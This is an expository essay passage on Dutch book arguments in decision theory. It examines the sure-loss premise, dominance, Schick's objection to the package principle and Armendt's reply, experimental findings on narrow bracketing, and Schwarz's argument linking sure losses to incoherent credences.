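A driver who cares only about money should pay, even though paying loses money in both rows and not paying is $10 better in each. This is because she will almost certainly lose $10 if she pays and $50 if she doesn't. The table is misleading because whether she gets a fine depends on whether she pays. We can fix this by using states she doesn't influence, "a warden checks the street" and "no warden checks the street". Paying then costs $10 in either state, while not paying costs $50 in the first and nothing in the second, so neither option dominates the other.

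If the better option's payoff varies from state to state, the sure-loss premise must therefore be limited to states that the agent's choice does not influence. Otherwise, the premise would imply that paying for parking is irrational.

The choice between buying the weather tickets and declining doesn't need this qualification. Declining pays $0 in every state, and buying loses at least ten cents, so the worst result of declining is better than the best result of buying. Even if buying the tickets somehow made rain more likely, the buyer would lose ten cents in the rain. The second expected-utility proof still works, since an average cannot exceed its largest term whatever the probabilities are. Buying therefore comes out worse even if we use different probabilities for buying and declining. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities an agent should use when her choice and the state are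 connected, but they can all agree that she should decline here.

### Does dominance need a defence?

A sceptic might ask why a rational agent has to avoid dominated options. The expected-utility proof will not satisfy someone who also doubts that rational agents maximise expected utility. Pacuit mentions a traditional defence of maximising expected utility, based on the law of large numbers. If someone makes enough similar choices, her average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. But Pacuit also raises the problem that if Ann and Bob start with €1,000 each and bet €1 on every toss of a fair coin, one of them will eventually go bankrupt and never benefit from the long run.

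The buyer of the weather tickets is ten cents poorer after a single purchase, so the case against buying them doesn't depend on the long run. Dominance may therefore be better justified than expected utility. Kenny Easwaran takes this view in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, treating dominance as the most basic preference that rationality requires and using it to justify a version of decision theory based on expected value. Defending dominance by appealing to expected utility would be circular for anyone who follows Easwaran. The proof is still useful against people who accept expected utility for some other reason, because they cannot consistently approve of buying the tickets.

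The means-end argument does better as an answer to the sceptic, but it is so close to the dominance principle that it may be more of an explanation than an independent defence. The agent wants only money, and she knows that she will have more of it if she declines, whichever state is actual. If someone grants all this and still asks why she should decline, it is hard to think of a more obvious reason to give. For a single choice with a fixed payoff for declining, the dominance principle seems about as basic as anything one could use to support it, though the argument doesn't prove that dominance holds in every kind of decision problem.

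### A cent against a million dollars

A different objection is that sure losses don't deserve so much attention. Hájek points out that some financial mistakes are worse, such as choices with a greater expected loss, and Vineberg also questions the special status of sure losses. In Hájek's example of the penny and the million dollars, the gamble has an expected loss of $999,000, almost a hundred million times the sure loss of a penny. Anyone who wants to protect her money should worry far more about gambles like that.

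This objection would work against the claim that sure losses are the worst losses, but the sure-loss premise doesn't rank losses. If an agent can decline both of Hájek's options at no cost, choosing either one can be irrational, even though risking the million is a far bigger mistake than losing the penny.

A critic needs to know much less about an agent to fault her for choosing a sure loss than for choosing a risky bet, which is why philosophers find sure-loss packages useful. Suppose a bet wins $1 if an old bridge survives the winter and loses $100 if it collapses. Someone who is 50% confident that the bridge will survive has an expected loss of $49.50, while someone who is 99.5% confident has an expected gain of about $0.50. To tell whether a buyer is making a mistake, we need to know how confident she is, whether her evidence supports that confidence, and how much she would mind losing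 $100. None of this matters if she buys a package that she knows will lose a penny in every state.

### Irrational choices and costly ones

An agent who regularly accepts small sure losses can end up richer than one who never does. Suppose it rains on one day in ten. Jane buys both weather tickets every day for $1.10 and loses $36.50 over a year. Tom's credences obey the laws of probability, but he is 90% confident of rain every morning, so he buys a rain ticket each day for $0.80, expecting to make ten cents. His tickets pay out about 36 times in the year, and he loses roughly $255.

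Jane does better than Tom, but that doesn't justify her purchases. We should judge her choice each morning against what she could have done instead, and she would have had ten cents more if she had declined. Tom's purchases make sense given his credence in rain. His mistake is the credence itself, which he should have lowered after a few dry weeks.

Arkes and colleagues give a much more serious example of coherent credences that are badly wrong. Someone who is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% confident that it does, is coherent. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief held by Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa caused about 330,000 deaths by delaying a treatment programme. Someone who is 99.9% confident that HIV causes AIDS and 1% confident that it doesn't is incoherent, but would have made far better decisions.

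Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that inconsistent people lose money. One kind of inconsistency is a preference reversal, in which a person prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B when choosing between them, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer and without a ticket. Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles and found only four that tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result. Participants in these experiments learned quickly. In one, by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the rate of reversals started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of such trading, and was below 5% after the ninth.

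Other studies in the review cast doubt on a general link between consistency and success. Among 125 academics, nearly all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs. Berg, Eckel and Johnson tested more than 800 people on 72 problems and found that those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after controlling for household income and attitudes to risk. Arkes and colleagues add that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm is not evidence that it is harmless, because researchers may have taken the harm for granted and never measured it.

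These findings are good evidence against the idea that incoherence is generally expensive, but they have little bearing on the sure-loss premise, which concerns someone who knows that a package will lose and buys it anyway. The trading experiments fit the premise quite well, since most participants stopped reversing their preferences once it was visibly costing them money. But those losses built up over several trades, which makes it harder to say what the participants should have done.

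A choice can also be irrational without being important. Suppose someone who cares only about maximising her wealth has to hire one of two brokers for a year and cannot change how either works. The first never buys a losing package. The second wastes ten cents on a pair of weather tickets every week but earns her $1,000 more on everything else over the year. She should hire the second, because she will end up $994.80 better off. She would do better still with the extra $1,000 and no weather tickets, but neither broker offers that, so she cannot avoid the small losses without giving up the larger gain.

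Pettigrew makes a related point in *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument*. Credences that lead someone to a dominated choice in one decision might lead her to very profitable choices in many others, and she may be unlikely ever to face the first decision. Pettigrew agrees that making the dominated choice is irrational, but denies that it is so bad that credences are irrational merely because they could lead to it.

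A wealth-maximiser also should not put unlimited effort into avoiding sure losses. Arkes and colleagues note that someone with *n* beliefs would have to compare *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check that each is consistent with every other. The same formula applies to bets, so a bettor choosing among 150 tickets has 11,175 pairs to check. At one pair per second, that would take over three hours, without counting larger combinations. If she can save only ten cents, she has better uses for her time. But if she happens to notice that two of the tickets would together lose her ten cents, she loses nothing by declining them.

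## Accepting bets one by one and accepting them together

The weather bettor, whose credences are 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, turns down the two tickets when she considers them as a pair. Suppose instead that two sellers each leave her an order form, one for the rain ticket at $0.50 and one for the no-rain ticket at $0.60, and she considers separately whether each ticket is worth its price. By her credences both are, so she signs both forms and buys the package she would have refused.

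This is an easy mistake to make, because neither ticket alone is sure to lose money, and she sees the ten-cent loss only when she adds up the two forms. Once she sees it, she has a good reason to tear one of them up. A Dutch book argument therefore needs a further assumption to get from her opinion of each ticket to her acceptance of both.

### The package principle

The usual assumption is the package principle. For two bets *A* and *B*, it can be written as:

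*v*(*A* and *B*) = *v*(*A*) + *v*(*B*)

Here *v* is the most the agent would pay, and "*A* and *B*" means holding both bets, not one bet that pays only if both propositions are true.

Many goods break this rule. Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, mentions a hen and a rooster, which are worth more as a pair, and a coat and a sweater, which are worth less together because someone who has one needs the other less. Bets can interact too. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) gives the example of a man who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a $6 cab. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and he would make the same bet on five. But he won't make both bets, because there is a two-in-three chance that neither number comes up and he has to walk home.

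That man wants a ride, so he isn't only trying to maximise his wealth. But one bet can affect the value of another even for someone who wants only money. Schwarz imagines an agent who has already bet that she will buy no more bets today. If that bet pays $100, she should refuse a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, even if it costs one cent and however confident she is of rain. The value of one bet also depends on another for the Kelly bettor from earlier, because the heads and tails tickets are worth more to her as a pair than separately.

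### Schick's objection

Frederic Schick argued in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) that the Dutch book argument depends on the package principle and that a rational agent needn't accept that principle. The three bets on the horse race illustrate his objection most clearly. The agent's credences are 0.4 in *A*, 0.2 in *B* and 0.5 in "*A* or *B*", and she loses ten cents if she prices each bet alone.

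Now suppose she takes account of the bets she already has. She buys the ticket on *A* for $0.40 as before. If she also buys the ticket on *B*, the two together will be equivalent to a ticket on "*A* or *B*", which she values at $0.50. The second ticket therefore adds only $0.10 to the value of what she has, and she won't pay $0.20 for it.

| Trade | Each bet priced alone | Each bet priced in light of the others |
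|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on *A* | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Buys the ticket on *B* | −$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| Sells the ticket on "*A* or *B*" | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.10 | $0.00 |

The prices in the last column depend on the order of the offers. If the ticket on *B* came first, she would pay $0.20 for it and then $0.30 for the ticket on *A*. The total would still be $0.50, because each price is how much the new ticket adds to the value of everything she holds. An opponent can't guarantee that she loses money this way, although her credences break the additivity law.

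The sure loss in the middle column thus has two causes, credences that don't add up as probabilities do and a habit of adding up the values of separate bets. Changing either one would prevent the loss. We can't tell which one to blame if we know only that an agent is open to a sure loss.

An agent can accept a sure loss even when her credences are perfect. Suppose the Kelly bettor has $200 and owes one person $100 if a fair coin lands heads and another person $100 if the same coin lands tails. She is certain to owe exactly $100. Each person offers to release her for $58. We saw that she would pay up to $58.58 to cancel a single such obligation, so if she makes the mistake of considering each offer as if the other debt did not exist, she accepts both and pays $116. She then has $16 less than if she had refused both, however the coin lands.

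Nobody in this dispute defends buying a package that one knows will lose money. Schick's agent avoids the sure loss because she looks at the total, as the sure-loss premise requires. The objection is to the next step in the Dutch book argument, the inference from the loss to a fault in her credences.

### Two prices for one thing

Armendt replies that how an agent would adjust her prices after each purchase is irrelevant. The laws of probability concern the credences she has at one time, so the critic must find a failure of the package principle among the values she has at that time. The critic can find one, because before any bets take place the agent might value the ticket on *A* at $0.40, the ticket on *B* at $0.20, and the pair at $0.50.

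The disagreement then comes down to two equations:

*v*(*A*) + *v*(*B*) = *v*(*A* and *B*) = *v*("*A* or *B*")

The first equation is the package principle. The second holds because the pair of tickets and the single ticket pay the same amount in every state. Anyone who denies the second equation is willing to pay different prices for the same thing depending on how it is described, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". Armendt considers this a flaw even if it never costs the agent money, and thinks it underlies Ramsey's complaint about people who break the laws of probability.

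If an agent's credence in "*A* or *B*" differs from the sum of her credences in *A* and *B*, and each ticket's price matches her credence, at least one of the equations must be false. The first equation is a premise of the Dutch book argument, and the conclusion is that she violates the second. Schick's agent violates the first instead. She prices the pair at $0.50 however anyone describes it.

Patrick Maher makes a related criticism of philosophers who no longer rely on the loss of money and use the bets only to illustrate an inconsistency in how the agent evaluates her options. In a 1997 paper on these "depragmatised" arguments, Maher objects that they tend to beg the question against their most interesting opponents. Someone who thinks that credences needn't be additive has no reason to grant that the values of bets must be, and without that assumption there is no inconsistency to illustrate.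 Maher prefers to defend the laws of probability with axioms about rational preference, but a determined opponent can reject those axioms for much the same reason.

Armendt makes a similar observation about the best-known theories of this kind. Expected utilities are additive in these theories, but this does not settle the matter in favour of the package principle, because each theory derives additivity from a substantial assumption. One example is the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which states where two options have the same result should make no difference to the choice between them. A critic who doubts that values must be additive can doubt this principle too.

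### Armendt's defence

Armendt's own defence of the package principle starts from stake-invariance, the assumption that a person's confidence in a proposition does not depend on how much is at stake. In Armendt's example, John leaves home without an umbrella, not much bothered about a possible storm, and then learns that his sister is out at sea in a small sailboat. He will now think much harder about the weather, and he may take precautions he wouldn't have taken just to keep himself dry. But unless the news about his sister is evidence about the weather, it seems odd to say that his degree of belief in a storm depends on whether she is on the boat.

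The natural explanation for why a package of bets might be worth less than the sum of its parts is that losing twice is more than twice as bad as losing once, as it is for the man who needs his bus fare. The same should then be true of two $1 tickets on rain, which together are just a $2 ticket on rain. But if the $2 ticket is worth less than twice as much as the $1 ticket, the agent's betting rate changes with the stake, and we can't read her credence off her bets. Armendt concludes that the critic has rejected the whole approach of measuring belief by betting, rather than found a fallacy in the Dutch book argument.

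The Kelly bettor illustrates the connection. She would pay $43.84 for a $100 ticket on heads but only $76.39 for a $200 ticket, well short of twice as much. With small stakes, both problems nearly disappear. She would pay 99.75 cents for a $2 ticket, only about an eighth of a cent less than twice her price for a $1 ticket. The package principle is off by the same amount, since she values a $1 ticket on heads and a $1 ticket on tails at 99.88 cents when priced separately and added up, and at exactly $1 when priced together. For this reason Armendt allows the defender to assume stake-invariance only within a suitable range of stakes. Bets outside that range may be poor guides to what someone believes, but that doesn't matter if the bets in the argument are small.

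This is a good answer to the bus-fare example and others like it, but, as Armendt acknowledges, it does not prove the package principle. It covers cases where the whole is worth less than the sum of its parts because losses accumulate. Armendt admits that it doesn't rule out the opposite case, where the whole is worth more, but finds plausible examples of this harder to find. The one example offered is a person who would pay more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrower ones together.

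Imprecise credences provide a better example. Elga's agent has a confidence in *H* that spans 10% to 80%. If she cautiously values each option at its lowest expected payoff across that range, she will pay $0.10 for a $1 ticket on *H* and $0.20 for a $1 ticket on its negation, but $1 for the pair, because the pair is certain to pay $1. Her prices are stake-invariant, since she would pay ten times as much for tickets that paid $10, but she will pay more than three times as much for the pair as for the two tickets separately.

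Armendt sets vague beliefs aside at the start, so the defence works only against critics who agree that credences are precise.

### Does it help if money has linear value?

The diminishing value of money explains the Kelly bettor's prices, and the need for a bus fare explains why the man with $2 won't bet on both numbers. Neither explanation applies to an agent who values money linearly, caring equally about every extra dollar. In any given state, the value she places on the combined payoff of two bets is the sum of the values she places on each payoff, so one might expect the problem to disappear for her.

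However, she has to price the bets before she knows which state she is in, so her credences matter too. In the horse race, she can price the pair of tickets at $0.60 by adding her credences in *A* and in *B*, or at $0.50 by using her credence in "*A* or *B*", since the pair pays whenever that is true. A dollar is worth the same to her in both calculations, so the prices differ only because her credences are inconsistent with each other.

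Linear value does make Schick's way out harder to justify. The ticket on *B* pays an extra dollar if *B* wins and nothing otherwise, whether or not the agent also has a ticket on *A*. A ticket that pays only if *A* wins doesn't make her richer if *B* wins. So if she is 20% confident in *B* and values every dollar equally, why should the ticket on *B* be worth twenty cents to her when she has no other bets and only ten cents when she has one on *A*? She can't answer that dollars have become less valuable to her.

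The argument behind this question relies on a principle about differences. If an agent values every dollar equally, and in each state an offer would change her payoff by the same amount whatever else she holds, then her other bets shouldn't affect whether she accepts it. This principle is very plausible for someone with precise credences, but less obvious for the cautious agent with imprecise ones. If she already has the ticket on *H*, she will pay up to $0.90 for the ticket on its negation, rather than $0.20, because buying it turns an uncertain dollar into a certain one. She can explain the increase by the uncertainty that the second ticket removes, without appealing to the value of money.

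So linear value alone doesn't establish the package principle. But if value is linear, an agent with precise but incoherent credences who wants to avoid the Dutch book as Schick suggests needs a reason other than money for changing her price. She can change it without being inconsistent, but nothing about Schick's three bets gives her such a reason.

### A choice that most people get wrong

People often evaluate gambles one at a time, even when all the gambles are on the same page. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions together, with hypothetical amounts of money, and told them to look at both decisions before answering.

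| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Gain $240 for sure (84% chose this) | 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Second decision | Lose $750 for sure (13%) | 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss.

The popular combination gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better on either outcome, at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman described the two combinations this way to 86 respondents, all of them chose the better one.

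Tversky and Kahneman explain the original choices with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point. Gaining $240 therefore feels more than 24% as good as gaining $1,000, which favours the sure gain. Losing $750 feels more than 75% as bad as losing $1,000, which favours the gamble. Both choices make sense psychologically, but people who make them separately don't notice what they add up to.

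The pattern persisted when real money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 126 people a version with the amounts divided by 50 and told them that one participant in ten would play for real. They added a third decision with only positive outcomes so that nobody would lose money overall. Sixty percent still chose the inferior combination, and 6% chose the superior one.

### Dominated, but not a sure loss

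These experiments are not tests of the sure-loss premise. The popular combination is not a sure loss, since it has a 25% chance of a $240 gain. It isn't even dominated in the state-by-state sense used so far. The two gambles depend on separate chance events, which gives four possible states:

| Risky gain | Risky loss | Probability | Sure gain and risky loss | Risky gain and sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
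| Pays $1,000 | Costs nothing | 6.25% | +$240 | +$250 |
| Pays $1,000 | Costs $1,000 | 18.75% | −$760 | +$250 |
| Pays nothing | Costs nothing | 18.75% | +$240 | −$750 |
| Pays nothing | Costs $1,000 | 56.25% | −$760 | −$750 |

In the third row, the popular combination turns out $990 better. The experimenters found a violation of first-order stochastic dominance. One option dominates another in this sense if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of getting that amount or more, and for some amounts a better chance. Both combinations give a 25% chance of ending up ahead and a 75% chance of ending up behind, but the unpopular one gains $250 instead of $240 and loses $750 instead of $760. An agent who cares only about how much money she gets and how likely she is to get it has no reason to prefer the popular combination.

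The experiment also differs from a Dutch book in that the experimenters stated all the probabilities. Participants didn't have to form their own credences, so their inferior choices are not evidence that their credences were incoherent. Someone who accepted the stated odds and valued money linearly would take the risky gain, since its expected value is $250, and would be indifferent between the two losses. Participants made the inferior choices because their attitudes to risk differed between gains and losses and they didn't look at the total. In this respect they resemble the Kelly bettor with two debts more than the agent at the horse race.

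### A theorem about deciding in isolation

Economists call this habit narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer applies her preferences to each decision separately, while a broad bracketer applies them to the combined results. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) generalized Tversky and Kahneman's example. They proved that, with one exception, every narrow bracketer will choose a stochastically dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions, each with just two options.

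The proof uses the agent's risk premium for a gamble, which is the gamble's expected value minus the sure amount that she considers equally good. Suppose a gamble *L* has expected value *m* and her risk premium for it is *π*. She then considers *L* as good as *m* − *π* for sure. Suppose also that adding a fixed sum *d* to every outcome of *L* lowers her risk premium to *π*′. She then considers the new gamble as good as *m* + *d* − *π*′ for sure.

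She now faces two decisions. In the first she can have *L* or a sure amount just above *m* − *π*, and she takes the sure amount. In the second she can have the new gamble or a sure amount just below *m* + *d* − *π*′, and she takes the gamble. She ends up with the risk of *L* plus about *m* − *π* + *d*. The opposite choices would have given her the same risk plus about *m* + *d* − *π*′, so her choices cost her nearly *π* − *π*′.

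In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the risky gain is the risky loss with $1,000 added to each outcome. The risky gain has an expected value of $250, so people who took the sure $240 instead had a risk premium of at least $10 for it. People who gambled on the loss had a risk premium of zero or less for that gamble. For people who made both choices, the two premiums differ by at least $10, and $10 is the amount they gave up.

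The argument works even for an agent who is always risk-averse, such as the Kelly bettor. Suppose she has $200 and is offered a choice between $44 and a 50% chance of $100. Taking the $44 would leave her with $244, while the gamble is as good to her as having the square root of 300 × 200, or about $244.95, so she gambles. Separately, she owes $100 if another fair coin lands heads, and can pay $58 to cancel the debt. Paying would leave her with $142, while keeping the debt is as good to her as having the square root of 200 × 100, or about $141.42, so she pays. Together, her choices give her an even chance of gaining $42 or losing $58. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of gaining $44 or losing $56.

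The theorem does not apply to agents whose risk premium for a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every outcome. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Agents who value money linearly are the simplest example, because their risk premium is always zero. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that a person with any other preferences doesn't have to be a complete narrow bracketer to choose a dominated combination. If she gives even a tiny weight to each decision in isolation, there is some pair of choices in which she will do so.

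The exception is even narrower when the gambles are not independent. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that de Finetti's Dutch book theorem then has a counterpart for narrow bracketers, because unless such an agent is risk-neutral, some series of choices will lead her to a dominated combination. The Kelly bettor's debts on heads and tails are an example, in which the combination is an avoidable sure loss. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the conflict to cases in which some decisions share a bracket. It shows that an agent who satisfies dominance cannot group her sources of income in any nontrivial way, although coarser groups make dominance easier to satisfy.

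### Later experiments

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original experiment in London with small real stakes, dividing the amounts by 100 and using pounds. Of the 53 participants who made the decisions separately, 28% chose the dominated combination, far fewer than in 1981. Another 45 saw all four combinations displayed as a single choice, and none of them picked it. When the amounts were as large as in the original and no real money was paid, 54% of those deciding separately chose the dominated combination.

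They also surveyed a sample of the American public about large hypothetical sums, using the original problem and some new ones. The table gives the share who chose the dominated combination in each format.

| Problem | As two decisions | As one combined choice |
|---|---|---|
| London, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Survey, the original problem | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, a problem with an average cost of $50 | 50% | 29% |
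| Survey, a problem with an average cost of $75 | 40% | 3% |

Assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk, they estimate that people made about 89% of the survey decisions in isolation. Respondents who correctly answered three maths questions chose dominated combinations somewhat less often, and those with a bachelor's degree somewhat more often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

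*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) argues that a dislike of complicated gambles can't explain the results, because the two combinations are about equally complicated and one is the other plus a sure gain. A person who disliked complexity but looked at the totals would still take the extra money.

In the original experiment, a person who chooses the dominated combination cannot be a broad bracketer, but we learn little about everyone else, and no pattern of answers could show that narrow bracketing is false. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, set out to fix this by having people divide budgets in several related decisions, so that each way of bracketing could be shown to be false. They ran three experiments, on investments, on sharing money with others, and on shopping for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had fixed.

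Depending on the experiment, 40–43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–15% with broad bracketing. About half fitted neither pattern. When Ellis and Freeman assigned each person to the account that described them best, allowing for how much each account predicted, they classified 73% as narrow bracketers and 14% as broad ones. Very few people were in between, which Ellis and Freeman take to suggest that narrow bracketing is a rule of thumb that people either use or don't use.

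People also consider choices one by one outside gambling. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (2021), online workers earned money by decoding letters into numbers. Their average willingness to do extra work changed by 13–28% depending on whether they considered it separately or together with their other work.

### What this behaviour can show about a norm

A choice isn't rational just because most people make it. Nobody had shown the 73% who chose the inferior combination that it was inferior, so their choice isn't evidence that they reject dominance. For the same reason, it wouldn't be a counterexample to the sure-loss premise even if their package had been sure to lose money.

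The combined choices are better evidence of what people think of dominance, because those respondents could see what they were giving up. Tversky and Kahneman compare the two formats to views of a mountain range from different places. If one peak looks taller from one place and another looks taller from the other, at least one impression is wrong, and a traveller who notices this will want to reconsider. With preferences there is usually no way to measure which view is correct, but they think the combined view is clearly better in this problem. This is a reasonable reading of a unanimous result, but the 86 people who saw the combinations were answering a different question from the original 150. A more direct test would have been to show the original participants their totals and ask whether they wanted to change their answers.

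Tversky and Kahneman do not call every such mistake irrational, because looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort. An investor with hundreds of holdings could not combine them all without a computer. Effort is a weaker excuse when there are only two decisions on a page. *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* argues that the tasks in its experiment were so easy to combine that saving mental effort could not justify failing to do so. Rabin and Weizsäcker go further and describe choices like those in their experiments as bad by every normative standard that they know of.

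The result that most weakens an appeal to popular opinion comes from a survey problem in which 29% chose the dominated combination even when they saw it as a single option. That option offered an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, while the better one offered an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation, but they tentatively suggest that people may have liked an option with fewer numbers, or that the $1,000 loss looked worse beside a small gain. The money was hypothetical, so people lost no money by answering carelessly. Still, a defender of dominance shouldn't rest the case on everyone's agreeing with it once they see the totals.

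## Whether the fault lies in the beliefs, the aims or the choice

Even if a pure wealth-maximiser is irrational when she knowingly accepts an avoidable sure loss, we still don't know what is wrong with her. The Kelly bettor who considered her two debts separately paid $116 to escape a certain bill of $100, although her credence in heads was exactly right. An argument for the laws of probability has to show that the fault lies in the agent's credences, rather than in her aims or her way of choosing.

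Showing that incoherent credences can be expensive does not show that they are unreasonable as beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a Dutchman who exploits people with incoherent credences and a Frenchman who rewards them richly. If the Frenchman exists, incoherent credences are useful, but they are no more reasonable as beliefs. Similarly, a million-pound prize for believing that the moon is made of cheese would make that belief profitable without making it sensible. Philosophers therefore distinguish practical rationality, which concerns how well an agent's choices serve her aims, from epistemic rationality, which concerns whether her beliefs are reasonable as beliefs. The sure-loss premise is about practical rationality, whereas probabilism is about epistemic rationality.

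### Schwarz's argument

Schwarz tries to connect the two with an imaginary agent. Let X be anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. X may have no interest in money and may never face a bet. But there could be another agent, Y, with exactly the same credences and very strange desires. Whenever someone offers Y a bet, she cares only about how much money she will make from that bet. If she can buy a ticket for $*x* that pays $1 if it wins, she assigns a utility of 1 − *x* to buying it and winning, −*x* to buying it and losing, and 0 to declining. She always chooses an option with the highest expected utility. Now suppose someone offers her, one at a time, the bets that make up a Dutch book.

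Schwarz argues from five premises:

1. If an agent's stable credences should obey the laws of probability, then all her credences should.
2. If X is epistemically rational, so is Y.
3. Y is irrational if the deals she accepts add up to an avoidable sure loss.
4. If an agent makes irrational choices, then her beliefs are irrational, her desires are irrational, or she fails to maximise expected utility.
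5. Y's desires are not irrational.

Y maximises expected utility by stipulation, so the last three premises imply that the fault lies in her beliefs. X has the same beliefs, so X is epistemically irrational too.

The first premise covers only stable credences, meaning those that would not change if the agent made the bets in question. A credence in "I will buy no bets today" is not stable, because buying a ticket on that proposition makes it false. Schwarz's argument therefore applies to Y only if some of her stable credences are incoherent. X might be incoherent only about odd propositions like this one, in which case the argument would not apply. Schwarz replies that the laws of probability are supposed to be general requirements of consistency, whatever the subject matter. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar point about a ticket on some fact about distant planets. It may be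 impossible to cash the ticket in our lifetimes, but the laws of probability should be the same for planets as for ball games.

Schwarz adds that incoherence tends to spread. The bettor at the horse race has credences of 0.4 in *A*, 0.2 in *B* and 0.5 in "*A* or *B*". If she at least makes sure that her credences in each proposition and its negation add up to 1, her credence in "neither horse wins" is 0.5 and her credence in "*A* does not win" is 0.6. But *A* fails to win exactly when *B* wins or neither does, and her credences in those two possibilities add up to 0.7, so she has broken the additivity law a second time. Keeping all such violations among the unstable credences would take careful arrangement.

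The second premise is hard to fault. X and Y differ in what they want, how they choose and whether someone is about to offer them bets. None of these differences seems relevant to whether a credence of 0.4 that a horse will win is reasonable, which depends on things like the horse's form.

### Does Y take the bets?

She does at the horse race. Suppose the opponent makes each price a cent better for her than her credences require, so that she has a positive reason to accept. She buys the ticket on *A* for $0.39, buys the ticket on *B* for $0.19, and sells a ticket on "*A* or *B*" for $0.51. Each bet has an expected utility of 0.01, which for the first is calculated as 0.4 × 0.61 − 0.6 × 0.39.

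| State | Buys *A* at $0.39 | Buys *B* at $0.19 | Sells "*A* or *B*" at $0.51 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true | +$0.61 | −$0.19 | −$0.49 | −$0.07 |
| *B* is true | −$0.39 | +$0.81 | −$0.49 | −$0.07 |
| Neither is true | −$0.39 | −$0.19 | +$0.51 | −$0.07 |

The weather bettor is a harder case. Her credences are 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and Hedden calculated that the rain ticket at $0.50 has an expected net payoff of −$0.05. A counterpart who maximises expected utility, with Schwarz's utilities for winning and losing, would turn it down. No set of weather bets that this counterpart would accept could guarantee her a loss. She accepts a bet only if 0.5 times its payoff in rain plus 0.6 times its payoff in dry weather is at least zero. If every bet she takes meets this condition, so does their total, which therefore can't be negative in both states.

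To make the argument apply to people like her, Schwarz could have Y work out what a ticket is worth before subtracting its price. She would then value the rain ticket at $0.50 and pay up to that amount. The two methods always agree when credences are coherent. Schwarz would have to explain why this second method is the right one for someone whose credences are incoherent, since the argument works only if nothing is wrong with how Y chooses.

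### The difficulty with Y's aims

Y loses seven cents whichever horse wins, and she could have kept her money by declining every bet. But Schwarz is somewhat reluctant to call this irrational, because Y doesn't care about the last column of the table. She wanted a good result from each bet as it was offered. In every row, one of the three bets turned out better for her than declining it would have. So none of her actual aims was certain to be better served by declining.

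Suppose three strangers each make one of these bets. Each has coherent credences, but they disagree with one another. The first gives *A* a credence of 0.4, the second gives *B* a credence of 0.2, and the third gives "*A* or *B*" a credence of 0.5. Together they are certain to lose seven cents to the bookmaker. Nobody would call any of them irrational for that reason, since none of them was trying to protect the group's money. Y's interests in her separate bets are no more connected than the strangers' interests in theirs.

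Schwarz would prefer Y to care about the total. The third premise would then be compelling, as an application of the sure-loss premise. But Y would no longer have a clear reason to accept every bet. Like Schick's agent, she could refuse to pay $0.19 for the ticket on *B* once she had the ticket on *A*.

Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, takes this second course. In it, the counterpart wants only to increase her wealth and values every extra pound equally. This makes the premise about loss much more convincing. The weak point is the claim that she will take all the bets, which the textbook derives from her willingness to take each one at a price equal to her credence.

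### Possible repairs

The argument needs no repair for two of the three laws of probability. Suppose Y's credence in "it will rain or it won't" is 0.9. She will sell a $1 ticket on it for $0.95, and so is certain to lose five cents on that single bet. Even someone who cares only about the present bet has failed by her own standard. Likewise, an agent with a credence of 2 in some proposition would pay $1.50 for a ticket that can't return more than $1. The difficulty arises with additivity, where the opponent needs several bets to produce the loss. Combining them into one deal wouldn't help the opponent, because Y would then care about its total payoff and decline it.

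Schwarz notes that Skyrms explains why an agent who cares about her total wealth would accept each bet in the corresponding argument about learning from evidence. This explanation doesn't extend to additivity.

A more promising repair separates Y's aim from her method. It assumes she wants as much total wealth as possible and pursues it by accepting any bet that has a positive expected effect on her wealth. This is a good method for someone with stable, coherent credences who values money linearly, and by the converse Dutch book theorem it will never lead that person to accept a sure loss. Y has the same aim and method, yet she loses seven cents. She differs from that person only in her credences, so it is natural to blame those.

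This is probably the best version of the argument, but the sure-loss premise applies only if Y knows that the bets will lose together. In that case, she can see that three bets she values at a cent each will cost her seven cents in total, and she takes them anyway. Part of the fault then seems to lie in sticking to a method that she can see has failed. A defender can answer that the method failed because of the credences she put into it. That is plausible, but it is a further judgement about what explains the failure, and someone on Schick's side could equally say that she should have looked at the total.

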